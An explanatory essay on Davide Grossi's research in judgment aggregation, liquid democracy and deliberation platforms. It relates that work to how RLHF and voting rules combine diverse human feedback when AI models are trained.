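# Davide Grossi's research on collective decisions and norms, and its bearing on combining human values in AI

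## Davide Grossi's work and the problem of combining people's judgments

Davide Grossi is a computer scientist and logician who studies how groups make decisions and how algorithms might help them. He is professor of Collective Decision Making and Computation at the University of Groningen and an associate professor at the University of Amsterdam. According to the biographical note to his inaugural lecture, *Computing Democracy* (2026), he took a philosophy degree at the Scuola Normale Superiore in Pisa and a doctorate in computer science at Utrecht, then held posts in Luxembourg, Amsterdam and Liverpool before moving to Groningen in 2017. Four strands of his work bear on how to combine many people's values. The first is judgment aggregation, which combines individual yes-or-no judgments on logically connected statements into one collective set. The second is liquid democracy, in which each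 person may vote directly or pass the vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. The third is algorithms for large online deliberations. The fourth and oldest is the logic of norms, meaning rules that specify what agents ought to do or what counts as what within an institution. His 2007 thesis, *Designing Invisible Handcuffs*, dealt with institutions for groups of artificial agents.

Much of this work belongs to social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences or judgments can be combined into a collective decision. The theory developed around elections and committees. It has lately been applied to AI as well, because AI companies train their models on the opinions of many people who disagree.

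### What happens when raters disagree

The main method for training a model on opinions is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe it in three steps. People first pick which of two outputs for the same prompt they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives an output a number predicting how much people would approve of it. Finally, they train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

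The usual method for the middle step assumes that each output has one true score, which raters report with some noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the probability that a rater prefers output y to output z is σ(r(y) − r(z)), where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1. Raters split evenly when the scores are equal and agree almost unanimously when the scores are far apart. This is sensible if everyone wants the same thing and sometimes makes mistakes, because a 60–40 split then shows that one output is slightly better. But the same split could come from two groups who know exactly what they want and want different things, and we can't tell which from the comparison counts.

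Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain what the fitted scores measure in that second situation. Suppose the developer knows exactly what share of raters prefers each output to each other one, and the reward model can give any output any score. At the best fit, for every output y, the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the comparison outputs z equals the average share of raters who prefer y to z. The first average rises whenever r(y) rises, so the scores must rank outputs in the order of the second. That second average is, up to scaling, the Borda count, which gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks it above a rival. In this idealised setting, reward training therefore ranks outputs as an election under Borda's rule would. Real training has sparse data and a limited model, so the match is only approximate.

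How much hangs on the rule is clear from an example that Conitzer and colleagues give, with 23 voters and three options.

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

Borda's rule puts C first with 25 points, against 24 for B and 20 for A. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs, which is based on head-to-head contests, picks B, so three respectable rules give three different winners. If these were raters comparing three chatbot answers, and every pair were equally common in the data, an idealised reward model would score C highest, even though 13 of the 23 prefer B to C.

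Small technical choices can change the rule used to combine judgments. Many developers replace a split among raters with the majority's verdict before they fit the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head majorities each option wins. With the 23 voters above, each option wins once, so all three tie. The last step of RLHF can then magnify the results of the earlier steps. In the idealised optimum, the model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(βr), up to a common scaling factor, where r is the answer's score and β sets how strongly training favours high scores. If β is large, even a tiny difference in score shifts a lot of probability.

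### The discursive dilemma

So far the raters have only compared whole answers. Developers can also ask for judgments on separate statements, such as whether an answer is true and whether it could hurt someone. Or they can ask which principles belong in a constitution, a written list of principles that an AI model is trained to follow. Such statements are logically connected, which creates a difficulty that can arise even when nobody ranks anything.

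In a hypothetical case, three raters judge a chatbot's answer, and all three agree that it should be given if and only if it is both accurate and harmless.

| | Accurate | Harmless | Should be given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Rater 2 | yes | no | no |
| Rater 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each rater's judgments are consistent, but the majority judgments are inconsistent, because most raters judge the answer accurate, most judge it harmless, and most say the model should withhold it. This is a discursive dilemma. Raters 2 and 3 agree that the model should withhold the answer, but for opposite reasons, and majority voting on each statement separately loses those reasons.

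One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the problem. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that none does, if the rule has to meet four conditions:

- It must work for any combination of judgments, as long as each person's own judgments are complete and consistent (universal domain).
- Everyone counts equally, so swapping two people's judgments changes nothing (anonymity).
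- The group's verdict on a statement depends only on what people think of that statement, and on the same pattern of support it treats every statement alike (systematicity).
- The group must take a position on every statement, and its positions must not contradict one another (collective rationality).

List and Pettit's theorem applies to any group of two or more people and any set of statements that includes two independent claims, their conjunction ("both are true") and the negations of all three.

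The table contains most of the proof. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that the verdict on a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Two raters accept "accurate", two accept "harmless", and two accept "should not be given", so the rule must accept all three statements or none. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it accepts none, the group must take the opposite position on each and hold that the answer is inaccurate, harmful and fit to give, which is also a contradiction. The proof extends to larger odd numbers of raters by adding pairs in which one rater answers yes to everything and the other answers no to everything. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three statements, so their support stays equal. With an even number of raters, an even split on "accurate" is enough, because the statement and its negation then have equal support.

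This argument does not rely on majority voting. Grossi and the philosopher and computer scientist Gabriella Pigozzi also note in their teaching notes, *Introduction to Judgment Aggregation* (2012), that the paradox is not limited to majority voting on each statement. The preface to their textbook, *Judgment Aggregation: A Primer* (2014), presents it as the first comprehensive account of the field, written largely for researchers in artificial intelligence and multi-agent systems, the study of many interacting software agents.

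Giving raters unequal weights does not rescue the rule, although anonymity looks like the easiest condition to give up. Anonymity is a basic demand on elections, but Conitzer and colleagues note that AI developers might have grounds to give more weight to experienced raters. The primer's chapter on impossibility uses winning coalitions, which the table can illustrate. A set of raters is winning if the group accepts a statement whenever exactly those raters accept it. By systematicity, the same sets win for every statement. Suppose raters 1 and 2 are a winning set, and so are raters 1 and 3. The group then accepts "accurate" and "harmless", and to stay consistent it must accept "should be given", which only rater 1 accepts. So rater 1 is a winning set alone. In general, the overlap of two winning sets always wins, and exactly one of any set and its complement wins. As long as the group follows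 its members when they are unanimous, the overlaps shrink until only one person remains, who is a dictator.

That leaves three conditions to relax, and the primer has a chapter on doing so. Its remedies lead to quite different outcomes for the three raters. The premise-based approach takes majority votes on "accurate" and "harmless" and derives the remaining judgment from them, so the model gives the answer. A sequential procedure takes the statements in some order, and earlier verdicts constrain later ones. If "should be given" comes first, the majority rejects it. "Accurate" then passes, and the group has to declare the answer harmful, although two of the three raters think it harmless. Distance-based rules look for the consistent set of judgments with the fewest total disagreements with the raters. Here the three raters' own positions tie, with four disagreements each. If the group must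 be unanimous to accept or reject a statement, it has no view on any of the three.

Another option is to restrict the domain. Majority voting gives consistent results if the raters can be lined up so that, for each statement, everyone who accepts it is on one side and everyone who rejects it is on the other. Political disagreement along a single left–right axis may come close to this. The three raters in the table can't be lined up this way, and it seems optimistic to expect that a worldwide population judging chatbot answers on every subject could be.

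### Arrow's theorem and the link between the two problems

The dilemma resembles an older problem in preference aggregation, which combines individual rankings or ratings of options into one collective ranking or choice. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any collection of individual rankings into a group ranking. He required the group ranking to be complete, to have no cycles, and to place A above B whenever everyone prefers A to B. He also required the group's ranking of A against B to depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition known as independence of irrelevant alternatives. With three or more options, only dictatorships meet all these conditions.

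Majority voting on each pair satisfies independence, but it gives the 23 voters a circular ranking, because one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. Borda's rule avoids the cycle by giving up independence. B beats C by 13 to 10 when A is off the ballot, but C finishes ahead of B when A is included, even though no voter has changed their mind about either. Under the same idealisation, reward training can reverse the order of two answers' scores because a third answer was in the comparison set. Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, models RLHF with several raters as this kind of aggregation and applies Arrow's theorem to it.

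Rankings can be translated into judgments. "A is better than B" becomes a statement that a person accepts or rejects, and the ban on cycles becomes a logical constraint among such statements. The circle of majorities is then an inconsistent set of collective judgments, much like the bottom row of the raters' table. In *Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2005) used a translation of this kind to derive Arrow's theorem, for rankings without ties, from a theorem about judgments. They took this to show that preference aggregation is a special case of judgment aggregation, where others had wondered whether the reverse was true.

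Grossi's answer was that both are right. His "Unifying preference and judgment aggregation" (2009) is one of a group of papers on how the two problems fit together. *From Preferences to Judgments and Back* states the result most compactly. It shows that each problem is a special case of the other when seen through logical semantics, the theory of what makes statements true. The less familiar route is from judgments to preferences. Roughly, someone who accepts some statements and rejects others has in effect ranked them on two levels, with the accepted ones on top. Because the translation runs both ways, Grossi could carry an impossibility result from each framework into the other. Dietrich and List had already derived Arrow's theorem from judgment aggregation, and Grossi added the opposite direction and a common logical language for both problems.

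This suggests that AI developers cannot avoid the difficulty by changing the form of the question, because related impossibility results apply whether raters give yes-or-no judgments or comparisons. This is an inference from the mathematics, as Grossi's papers on the subject predate the use of RLHF on language models by years.

### Grossi's place in the work on AI alignment

Researchers who bring social choice into AI alignment have drawn much more on Grossi's fields than on his results. Conitzer and colleagues, whose paper is the best-known call for using voting theory in this way, cite the primer once, for "judgments about propositions" in a list of things besides preferences that people have learned to aggregate. They cite Paulin when they suggest that people might delegate their right to give feedback, as in liquid democracy, and List and Pettit on the danger of logically inconsistent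 group conclusions. Grossi is not one of the paper's twelve authors. One of them, Jobst Heitzig, also co-wrote Grossi, Hahn and colleagues' *Enabling the Digital Democratic Revival* (2024), a white paper on digital democracy with 29 authors, but this is little more than a personal connection.

The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues has 145 references, none of them to Grossi. Grossi's *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026), however, relies on earlier work by Halpern and by Ariel Procaccia, who co-wrote the survey, about choosing a small set of ideas that represents a large group. The two lines of research share methods and some literature, but apply them to different things.

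Two entries in the CSAuthors database's listing *Davide Grossi* are less closely related to fitting AI to human values than their titles might suggest. One is the report of "Judgment Aggregation for Artificial Intelligence", a 2014 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. The seminar took place three years before the 2017 paper usually cited as the start of RLHF in its modern form. The other is "Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment" (2024), which uses "alignment" to mean how far the incentives of different agents agree, not how well AI fits human values. It is one of several papers by Grossi and the same co-authors on learning agents in public goods games, where each player gains by leaving the contributions to others.

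In his 2026 overview, Grossi discusses neither RLHF nor the alignment of AI with human values. He treats language models only as possible tools for deliberation, to be used with caution because nobody can in practice replicate their computations. In the published synopsis of his June 2026 inaugural lecture, he says that algorithms can make democratic practices more inclusive, responsive and legitimate, but he does not mention the training of AI models.

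## The view that voting theory should decide how AI training combines human feedback

AI developers who train a model on many people's feedback already combine those people's opinions by some rule, even if nobody chose it. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should choose the rule openly, with the help of social choice theory. They expect this to make the system fairer, because more people's input would count, and more accurate on questions of fact, because a varied group is less likely to miss something important. They also expect more people to accept the result. They leave the legal and political questions to other research.

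### Where a voting rule could enter training

Conitzer and colleagues start from a version of RLHF in which one rater ranks several answers to a prompt, and other raters rank the answers to other prompts. Disagreements between raters are then combined only when the reward model is trained. They propose that a jury should rank the same answers instead, and that a voting rule should merge the jury's rankings before developers fit the reward model. This would give the developer control of the rule, because reward training will preserve the order of a single merged ranking even if it behaves like Borda's rule. The obvious drawback is that each prompt needs several raters.

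Their other version of RLHF combines ratings at a later stage. Developers train a model ψ to predict how a person with features f would rate answer y to prompt x. They then describe N imaginary people who together resemble the population, and compute

ρ(x, y) = W(ψ(x, f₁, y), …, ψ(x, f_N, y)),

where W is a rule for combining ratings, such as the median. The language model then trains with ρ as its reward. People who never saw a prompt still count, and developers can correct for a pool of raters in which one group is too large.

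The paper also describes simulated collective decisions, in which an election replaces the reward. Simulated voters elect an answer, and the language model learns to imitate it. More radically, developers could skip this training. Whenever a user asked something, the model would write many candidate answers and the simulated voters would pick one.

The argument for an explicit rule is that different rules can pick different winners from the same votes. With the 23 voters of the earlier example, Borda's rule elects C and instant runoff elects A. Ranked pairs elects B, because it drops A's one-vote win over B, the narrowest of the three circular majorities. A developer who fits an ordinary reward model to these opinions will favour C, and may well believe that the data alone determined this result. A developer who wanted A could adopt instant runoff and truthfully report that the raters had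 elected A. Outsiders can't assess either claim unless they know the rule.

### Arrow's theorem and near-duplicate answers

Models can still be trained despite Arrow's theorem. Insofar as ordinary RLHF behaves like Borda's rule, it gets around the theorem by giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, so near-duplicate answers can change the result. Conitzer and colleagues point out that such "clones" are rare among restaurants but may be common among chatbot answers, and that Borda's rule handles them badly. Adding a fourth answer to the 23-voter example illustrates the problem.

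| Answers that voters compare | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| The same, plus an equally good copy of B | 32 | 35.5 | 35 | B |
| The same, plus a slightly worse copy of A | 43 | 35 | 40 | A |

In the second row the voters split evenly between B and its copy, and in the third they all prefer A to its copy. No voter has changed their mind about A, B or C. In RLHF, raters usually compare answers from a language model, so a model that tends to produce variants of one answer could affect which answer wins.

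Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, propose a different rule, the maximal lottery, which gives each answer a probability instead of naming one winner. In a game where two players each put forward an answer and a randomly chosen rater picks the better one, a maximal lottery is a way of mixing answers that no opponent can beat on average. If one answer beats every other head to head, it gets all the probability. If the majorities form a cycle, the lottery spreads the probability. For the 23 voters, it gives B a probability of 7/11, A 3/11 and C, Borda's winner, 1/11.

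The paper proves that an existing family of training methods, Nash learning from human feedback, aims at this lottery. To test it, Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. Each training set held 2,048 comparisons from a simulated population. In one population, two people in five ranked red first, green second and blue third, and the other three ranked blue first, red second and green third. A majority puts blue first, but red wins under Borda's rule, with 7 points to 6 for blue and 2 for green. The model trained with standard RLHF almost always answered red, but it answered blue when green was not an option. The model trained towards a maximal lottery answered blue in both cases. When the preferences formed a circle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, whereas the standard RLHF model settled on green.

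The experiment used one prompt, three one-word answers and simulated people, so it confirms that training can follow the theory only in a simple case. It doesn't show how well this works for long answers, where nobody can list all the options. A maximal lottery keeps irrelevant options from overturning a majority's preference, but when one answer beats all the others, it gives no probability to the answers a minority prefers. In the experiment, two people in five preferred red to blue, and the model almost never said red.

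### When the theorem about judgments applies

A better rule for ranking answers does not help if developers ask people about logically linked statements. In tutorial slides, Grossi gives one condition for the impossibility, which is that some set of three or more statements is inconsistent as a whole while every smaller part is consistent. A list of principles can easily contain such a set. Suppose raters vote separately on whether a model should give adults drug doses on request, treat teenagers like adults, and refuse to give teenagers drug doses. A rater can consistently accept any two of these principles, but not all three. If each of three raters accepts a different pair, every principle passes by two votes to one, and the resulting constitution is inconsistent.

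Numerical estimates, like yes-or-no votes, can become inconsistent when they are combined. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give the example of three experts who estimate a country's productivity, employment and GDP. GDP is productivity times employment, and each expert's figures fit this formula. But the median productivity of €106,000 and the median employment of 26 million imply a GDP of €2,756 billion, while the median GDP estimate is €2,900 billion. Something similar could happen if raters scored an answer's accuracy, harmlessness and overall quality, and the overall score depended on the other two.

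They prove that when three or more issues are connected in this way, no rule can meet all of six conditions. The first three are List and Pettit's universal domain, anonymity and collective rationality. The fourth is that, if the group splits between two positions, the rule must not favour one of them in advance. The fifth is that it must settle each issue only by people's opinions on that issue, and the sixth is that it must keep its verdict when one more person comes to share it.

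Dietrich and List show that any rule that accepts all consistent judgments must meet the last two conditions to be safe from strategic misreporting, even though these conditions look the easiest to drop. Conitzer and colleagues give the example of three raters whose honest scores for an answer are 3, 6 and 6. If the developer takes the average, the first rater can report 0 and pull the result from 5 down to 4, closer to the rater's honest score. The median stays at 6 whatever low score the rater reports. The median therefore works well for a single score, but it can produce contradictions when scores are linked.

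Dietrich and List discuss two ways to keep the median's judgments consistent. One is to restrict the inputs to cases where, for any two people, one gives scores at least as high as the other's on every issue. Someone is then in the middle on every issue, and the median adopts that person's consistent judgments. This would suit raters who differ only in how generous they are. The other is the premise-based approach, which takes the median on basic issues and derives the rest. For a constitution, people could vote on general principles, and developers could derive the specific rules from them. The result depends on which principles count as basic. In the teenager example, choosing any two principles as premises defeats the third, so whoever picks the premises decides what the model will do.

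List has said that the findings matter for AI, but his comment in LMU's *How groups make good decisions* (2026) concerns systems in which several agents merge information. Applying the findings to human feedback is an inference. The paper proves that the median becomes more accurate as groups grow, if people tend to be competent and their errors are independent after accounting for shared influences. Because this result assumes that there is a true answer, it may help with ratings of accuracy but offers little when people disagree about what is offensive.

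### Whose feedback, and what happens to disagreement

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tested some of these choices with human raters. Each of 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated five answers to prompts about gender on five scales, which gave 27,375 ratings. Raters of the same answer disagreed in about 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on different versions of the data.

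Models trained on liberals' feedback scored about 5 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback. The gap between models trained on White and Black raters' feedback was similar. Models trained on women's feedback scored about 3.5 points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more than which group gave the feedback.

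| Treatment of several ratings of one answer | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
| Take one rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information that majority voting removes. The figures support this only in part. Averaging also replaces several ratings with one, yet it did about as well as keeping them all. Unanimity did worst, but it also discarded most of the data. GPT-4o mini, another language model, scored the toxicity of every trained model. Its scores agreed with experts' judgments 85% of the time, but a single measure of toxicity is an odd choice for a study of how groups disagree about toxicity. The results do show that the method of combining ratings can change a model's behaviour substantially,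 which Conitzer and colleagues need for their argument.

The same data are a reason to doubt their plan to predict ratings from people's features, at least if those features are mainly demographic. Agreement on toxicity within each gender, political and ethnic group was only between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A rating predicted for a liberal woman, for example, would poorly represent the views of many liberal women.

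### Delegating the right to give feedback

Conitzer and colleagues also mention, in one sentence, that people could delegate their feedback rights, as in liquid democracy. Someone who cannot judge a medical answer could then pass the task to a nurse they trust, who could pass it on to a specialist. Grossi and his co-authors have studied liquid democracy in detail, but not for AI feedback, so everything that follows about raters is inferred from work on voting.

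Delegation can produce contradictions inside a single ballot. Suppose a fourth rater joins the three who judged whether an answer was accurate, harmless and fit to give, and delegates each question separately. Rater 2 decides on accuracy and on whether the model should give the answer, and rater 3 decides on harmlessness. The fourth rater's ballot then reads yes on accuracy, yes on harmlessness and no on giving the answer. This contradicts the fourth rater's own view that the model should give any accurate and harmless answer, even though both delegates were consistent. Christoff and Grossi (2017), in *Binary Voting with Delegable Proxy*, identified this problem and noted that it is unrealistic to expect voters to monitor all their delegates and fix such clashes.

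Under their remedy, everyone starts with a consistent opinion and copies their delegates' opinions only if the resulting ballot is consistent. The fourth rater would then keep their original ballot, which avoids the contradiction but makes the delegation useless in this case. The rater could also avoid the contradiction by delegating only the questions about accuracy and harmlessness and deriving the third answer, which applies the premise-based approach to one person.

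Christoff and Grossi also examined cycles, in which Ann delegates to Bob, Bob to Chris and Chris back to Ann, so that none of them votes. Suppose each of n people picks at random among voting yes, voting no and delegating to one of the n − 1 others. The probability that everyone delegates is ((n − 1)/(n + 1))ⁿ, which approaches 1/e², or about 14%, as the group grows. They stress that this estimate is not realistic, because people do not delegate at random. The more practical worry is that people in a cycle, and everyone who delegates to them, lose their representation. They suggest that voters who delegate should also state a default opinion, so that the majority of its members' defaults can settle a cycle.

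Whether people would delegate sensibly is a separate question. Bloembergen, Grossi and Lackner (2018), in *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy*, model voters who want their vote to reflect their own interests but must make an effort to learn them. A voter with accuracy q who spends effort e has a payoff of q − e. A voter who delegates has a payoff of q′p + (1 − q′)(1 − p), where q′ is the accuracy of the person who finally votes and p is the probability that the two have the same interests. For example, a rater who would be right 65% of the time with an effort of 0.05 gets 0.60 by voting. Delegating to someone who is 80% accurate and has a 70% chance of sharing the rater's interests gives 0.62. The rater therefore delegates, which lowers the accuracy of their vote from 65% to 62%.

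They proved that stable patterns of delegation exist if voting takes no effort, or if it is fixed who shares whose interests. The general case remained open. They also simulated networks of 250 voters with the same interests. When voters could revise their choices in turn, nearly all the votes ended up with one of the most accurate people. When everyone had to choose at the same time, an average effort of only 0.025 left up to half of the voters in well-connected networks stuck in cycles of delegation. When voting took no effort, delegation raised the average voter's accuracy but lowered the chance of a correct majority, because a few people cast most of the votes and their mistakes no longer cancelled out. A feedback system that sent most judgments to a few trusted experts could have the same weakness.

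Grossi has since studied this concentration of votes further. He and Yuzhe Zhang examined power in *Power in Liquid Democracy* (2020) and group accuracy when voters weight their proxies in *Tracking Truth by Weighting Proxies in Liquid Democracy* (2021). In *Delegations as Adaptive Representation Patterns*, Grossi and Nitsche (2025) argued that earlier models overstate the danger because they treat delegations as fixed. LiquidFeedback, software for liquid democracy, suspends a delegation whenever the person who made it acts directly. If everyone votes with probability one half, a vote that is d steps away reaches its destination with probability 0.5ᵈ. Someone at the end of a chain of 10,000 delegations can then expect to cast about two votes, while someone with 10,000 direct delegations can expect to cast about 5,001. Long chains therefore add little power, but popular delegates still have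 a lot.

Cycles also have a different effect in this model. As soon as one member votes, the cycle breaks and the others' votes go to that person. In a cycle of three people who each vote half the time, each person's vote counts with probability 7/8, compared with 1/2 if nobody delegated. Grossi and Nitsche conclude that cycles do no harm. This fits the earlier results if the effect depends on whether the software makes people give up their vote when they delegate, in which case cycles silence them, or uses the delegation only when they don't vote, in which case cycles help them.

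AI feedback may be a harder case than the one they had in mind. If each person takes part with probability a, a vote is passed along d steps with probability (1 − a)ᵈ. If half take part, a vote from ten steps away arrives about once in a thousand times. But few people would rate any given chatbot answer, and if only 1% did, the same vote would arrive about 90% of the time, so long chains could concentrate influence after all.

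### Baum's objections

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, objects to the idea that designers can leave an AI system's ethics to society. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024), he argues that designers must first decide who counts, how to measure people's values, and how to combine them. They can't leave these decisions to society, because the decisions determine what society's combined values are. Each decision also gives someone a chance to manipulate the outcome, while designers are building the system or once it is in use.

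| | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Count only allies | Kill rivals |
| How to measure values | Ask loaded questions | Forcibly assimilate rivals |
| How to combine values | Gerrymander | – |

After a genocide, a system that follows the values of everyone now alive would treat the people left alive as the whole of society, and could even reward the perpetrators. Baum concludes that such systems need either a separate ethical standard for telling good influence from bad or an ethical framework that does not rely on society's combined values.

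Conitzer and colleagues have partial replies. To settle whose feedback counts, they suggest representative samples, elected representatives, and people appointed to speak for small children and animals. They would let people choose how to give feedback, from approval votes to free text, and they warn that developers could abuse attempts to correct people's "true" values to remove inconvenient opinions. To limit manipulation, they point to the median and to rules under which nobody gains by voting through several accounts. A developer could also add copies of a favoured answer to the comparisons, which is close to gerrymandering, and rules that ignore near-duplicates would guard against this. These measures don't protect against someone who changes the population or its values before the vote, because a voting rule takes the voters and their opinions as given.

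Baum's charge of circularity applies to more than social choice. Someone must also choose the ethical framework that would replace it, and developers who use ordinary RLHF already decide whose views count when they hire raters. So the objection applies to developers who adopt a voting rule to avoid making ethical choices themselves, but it is weaker against those who publish their choice of voters, questions and rule and let others dispute it.

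## Grossi's own view: deliberation supported by algorithms that people can check

A voting rule can only choose among the options it is given. Grossi's research on online deliberation deals with an earlier stage, when people write their own proposals and react to one another's. Large groups do this through software called deliberation platforms, which also show them a summary of the discussion. Grossi wants people to be able to check the algorithms behind these platforms.

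In the 2024 white paper on digital democracy that he helped to coordinate, Grossi and colleagues argue that public participation will affect policy only if the process is transparent, open to everyone on fair terms, and fit for its purpose. In Taiwan, more than 4,000 people spent four weeks on the platform Polis discussing how to regulate Uber, and legislators adopted the results. The European Union's Conference on the Future of Europe had more than 52,000 active participants on its platform and produced 49 proposals, but it was unclear how the organisers had got from the discussions to the proposals.

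### A loop of ideas, reactions and summaries

In his 2026 overview, Grossi observes that hardly anyone has studied which algorithms deliberation platforms should use. He covers only platforms where people write at different times, because he thinks only these can handle tens of thousands of users. The algorithms on such a platform determine who says what and when, as rules of order do in a parliament.

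On deliberation platforms, people first propose ideas, either as separate statements, as on Polis, or as improvements to someone else's idea, as on LiquidFeedback. They then react to ideas, for example by approving or disapproving of them. The reactions form a table with a row for each person and a column for each idea, and most of its cells stay empty because nobody can read thousands of proposals. The platform turns this table into a summary that fits on a screen, a step that Grossi calls sense-making. People respond to the summary with new ideas, and the process repeats.

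Each step involves choices that affect the outcome. A platform can show everyone the same ranked list or send different ideas to different people, and an idea that few people see will collect few reactions. The summary matters even more because it is the only view anyone gets of the whole discussion.

### Two ways to score a representative slate

One kind of summary is a representative slate, a small set of ideas chosen to stand for the views of all participants. Suppose seven people approve ideas a and b, three others approve idea d, and the slate has room for two ideas. Grossi describes two rules for scoring possible slates. Under harmonic scoring, a person who approves ℓ of the ideas on the slate adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/ℓ to its score. Under coverage, a person adds 1 if they approve at least one idea on the slate, and 0 otherwise.

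| Slate | Harmonic score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | 7 × 1.5 = 10.5 | 7 |
| a and d | 7 × 1 + 3 × 1 = 10 | 10 |

Harmonic scoring picks a and b, while coverage picks a and d. The harmonic rule aims at proportionality, so a larger group gets more ideas, but each further idea for the same group counts for less. Once a is on the slate, b adds 3.5 points and d adds 3, so the minority narrowly loses. If the slate had a third place, d would win it, because a third idea that only the seven approve would add 7/3, or about 2.3. A list of the most popular ideas would never include d as long as the seven had other ideas they all approved.

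A slate chosen for coverage is meant to be diverse, so it includes d even if nine people approve a and b and only one approves d. A group may want this while it is still looking for ideas, since one person may have noticed a problem that the others missed. But the slate doesn't show how many people support each idea, so readers could mistake a nine-to-one split for an even one unless the platform also shows the numbers.

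### Finding a slate when most votes are missing

Anyone can compare all the slates by hand when there are ten people and three ideas, but choosing eight ideas from 400 gives about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ possible slates, and most of the votes are missing. Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues studied how to find a slate with high coverage under these conditions in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025).

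If all votes are known, a greedy method can build the slate by first picking the idea that the most people approve, then repeatedly adding the idea approved by the most people who have nothing on the slate yet. This always achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage. No fast method can guarantee more unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

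To deal with missing votes, Lindeboom and colleagues ask random samples of people about small bundles of ideas. Each bundle includes the ideas already on the slate, so the organisers can see which supporters of a new idea don't yet support anything on the slate. The number of questions needed to get close to the 63% guarantee grows only slightly faster than the number of ideas and doesn't depend on the number of people. If the organisers had to fix all the questions in advance, that number would grow at least as fast as the square of the number of ideas.

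The researchers tested this method, and a second one that improves a slate by swapping ideas, on 18 real Polis discussions and 100 synthetic ones. Every slate had eight places. With all votes known, the better of the two methods averaged 8.6% more coverage on the Polis data than a harmonic scoring method, and 6.3% more than a list of the most popular ideas. This advantage is expected, since both methods were designed for coverage. It is more surprising that harmonic scoring did slightly worse than the list of popular ideas.

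When each person saw on average only one bundle of 20 ideas, the methods still achieved 85–95% of the coverage they achieved with all votes. When a tenth of those answers were wrong, this fell to 70–80%, but with five bundles per person it returned to 85–95%. The mathematical guarantees require far more votes. For the Taiwanese discussion of Uber, with 197 statements and 1,921 voters, each person would have to go through about 700 million bundles for the swapping method's guarantee to hold.

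These figures come from a partly artificial electorate. Participants in the real discussions had seen only 18.2% of the statements on average, so the researchers had to fill in the other answers. They counted every missing or neutral vote as disapproval. They also removed statements that more than half of the voters approved, because keeping them would have made high coverage too easy to reach. True votes could only raise the coverage of a given slate, but Lindeboom and colleagues acknowledge that they could also widen the gap between slates found with few votes and slates found with all of them.

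### How compromises gather support

Slates summarise existing ideas, but people who deliberate also come up with new ones. *United for Change* (Elkind, Grossi and colleagues, 2020) models how people form coalitions around new proposals. People and proposals are points in a space, and a person approves a proposal if it is closer to them than the status quo is. Everyone starts in a coalition that backs some proposal. In a compromise, members of two coalitions move to a new proposal that they all approve, if the new coalition is larger than either of the old ones.

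In one of their examples, two coalitions of three people each reject the other's proposal. A new proposal halfway between them appeals to two people on each side, so those four form a new coalition and the other two do not join. The main theorem is that if every point in the space is available as a proposal, such two-way compromises always end with a coalition around a proposal that has the largest possible support, regardless of the order in which people make them.

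The theorem fails for packages of yes-or-no questions, which allow no answer in between. For example, five people might be considering three possible reforms. One person backs the first reform, one pair backs the second, and another pair backs the third. One member of each pair would also accept the first reform alone, so it could have three supporters. But a deal between any two of the coalitions brings together only two people, which is no more than each pair already has, so the coalitions stay as they are. Elkind and colleagues prove that with d questions, where d is at least three, success can require d coalitions to negotiate at once, and that with four questions it can require five.

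The model assumes that people are honest about what they approve. In the model, a deliberation succeeds if it finds the most popular proposal, even if a minority gets nothing. The paper also suggests that an AI bot on Polis or LiquidFeedback could propose compromises. The bot's role would be modest, because people could read its proposal and decide whether to support it without knowing how the bot found it.

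### Grossi's objection to language models

In the 2026 overview, Grossi advises "a certain level of caution" about using deep learning, the technique behind language models, in democratic deliberation. He thinks democratic decisions should be transparent, meaning that people can easily replicate the process that led to them. He argues that replicating a language model's computation is not feasible, even with the random seeds (the numbers that fix the model's random choices), because it involves trillions of parameters. And people can't justify a computation to a user if they can't replicate it in practice.

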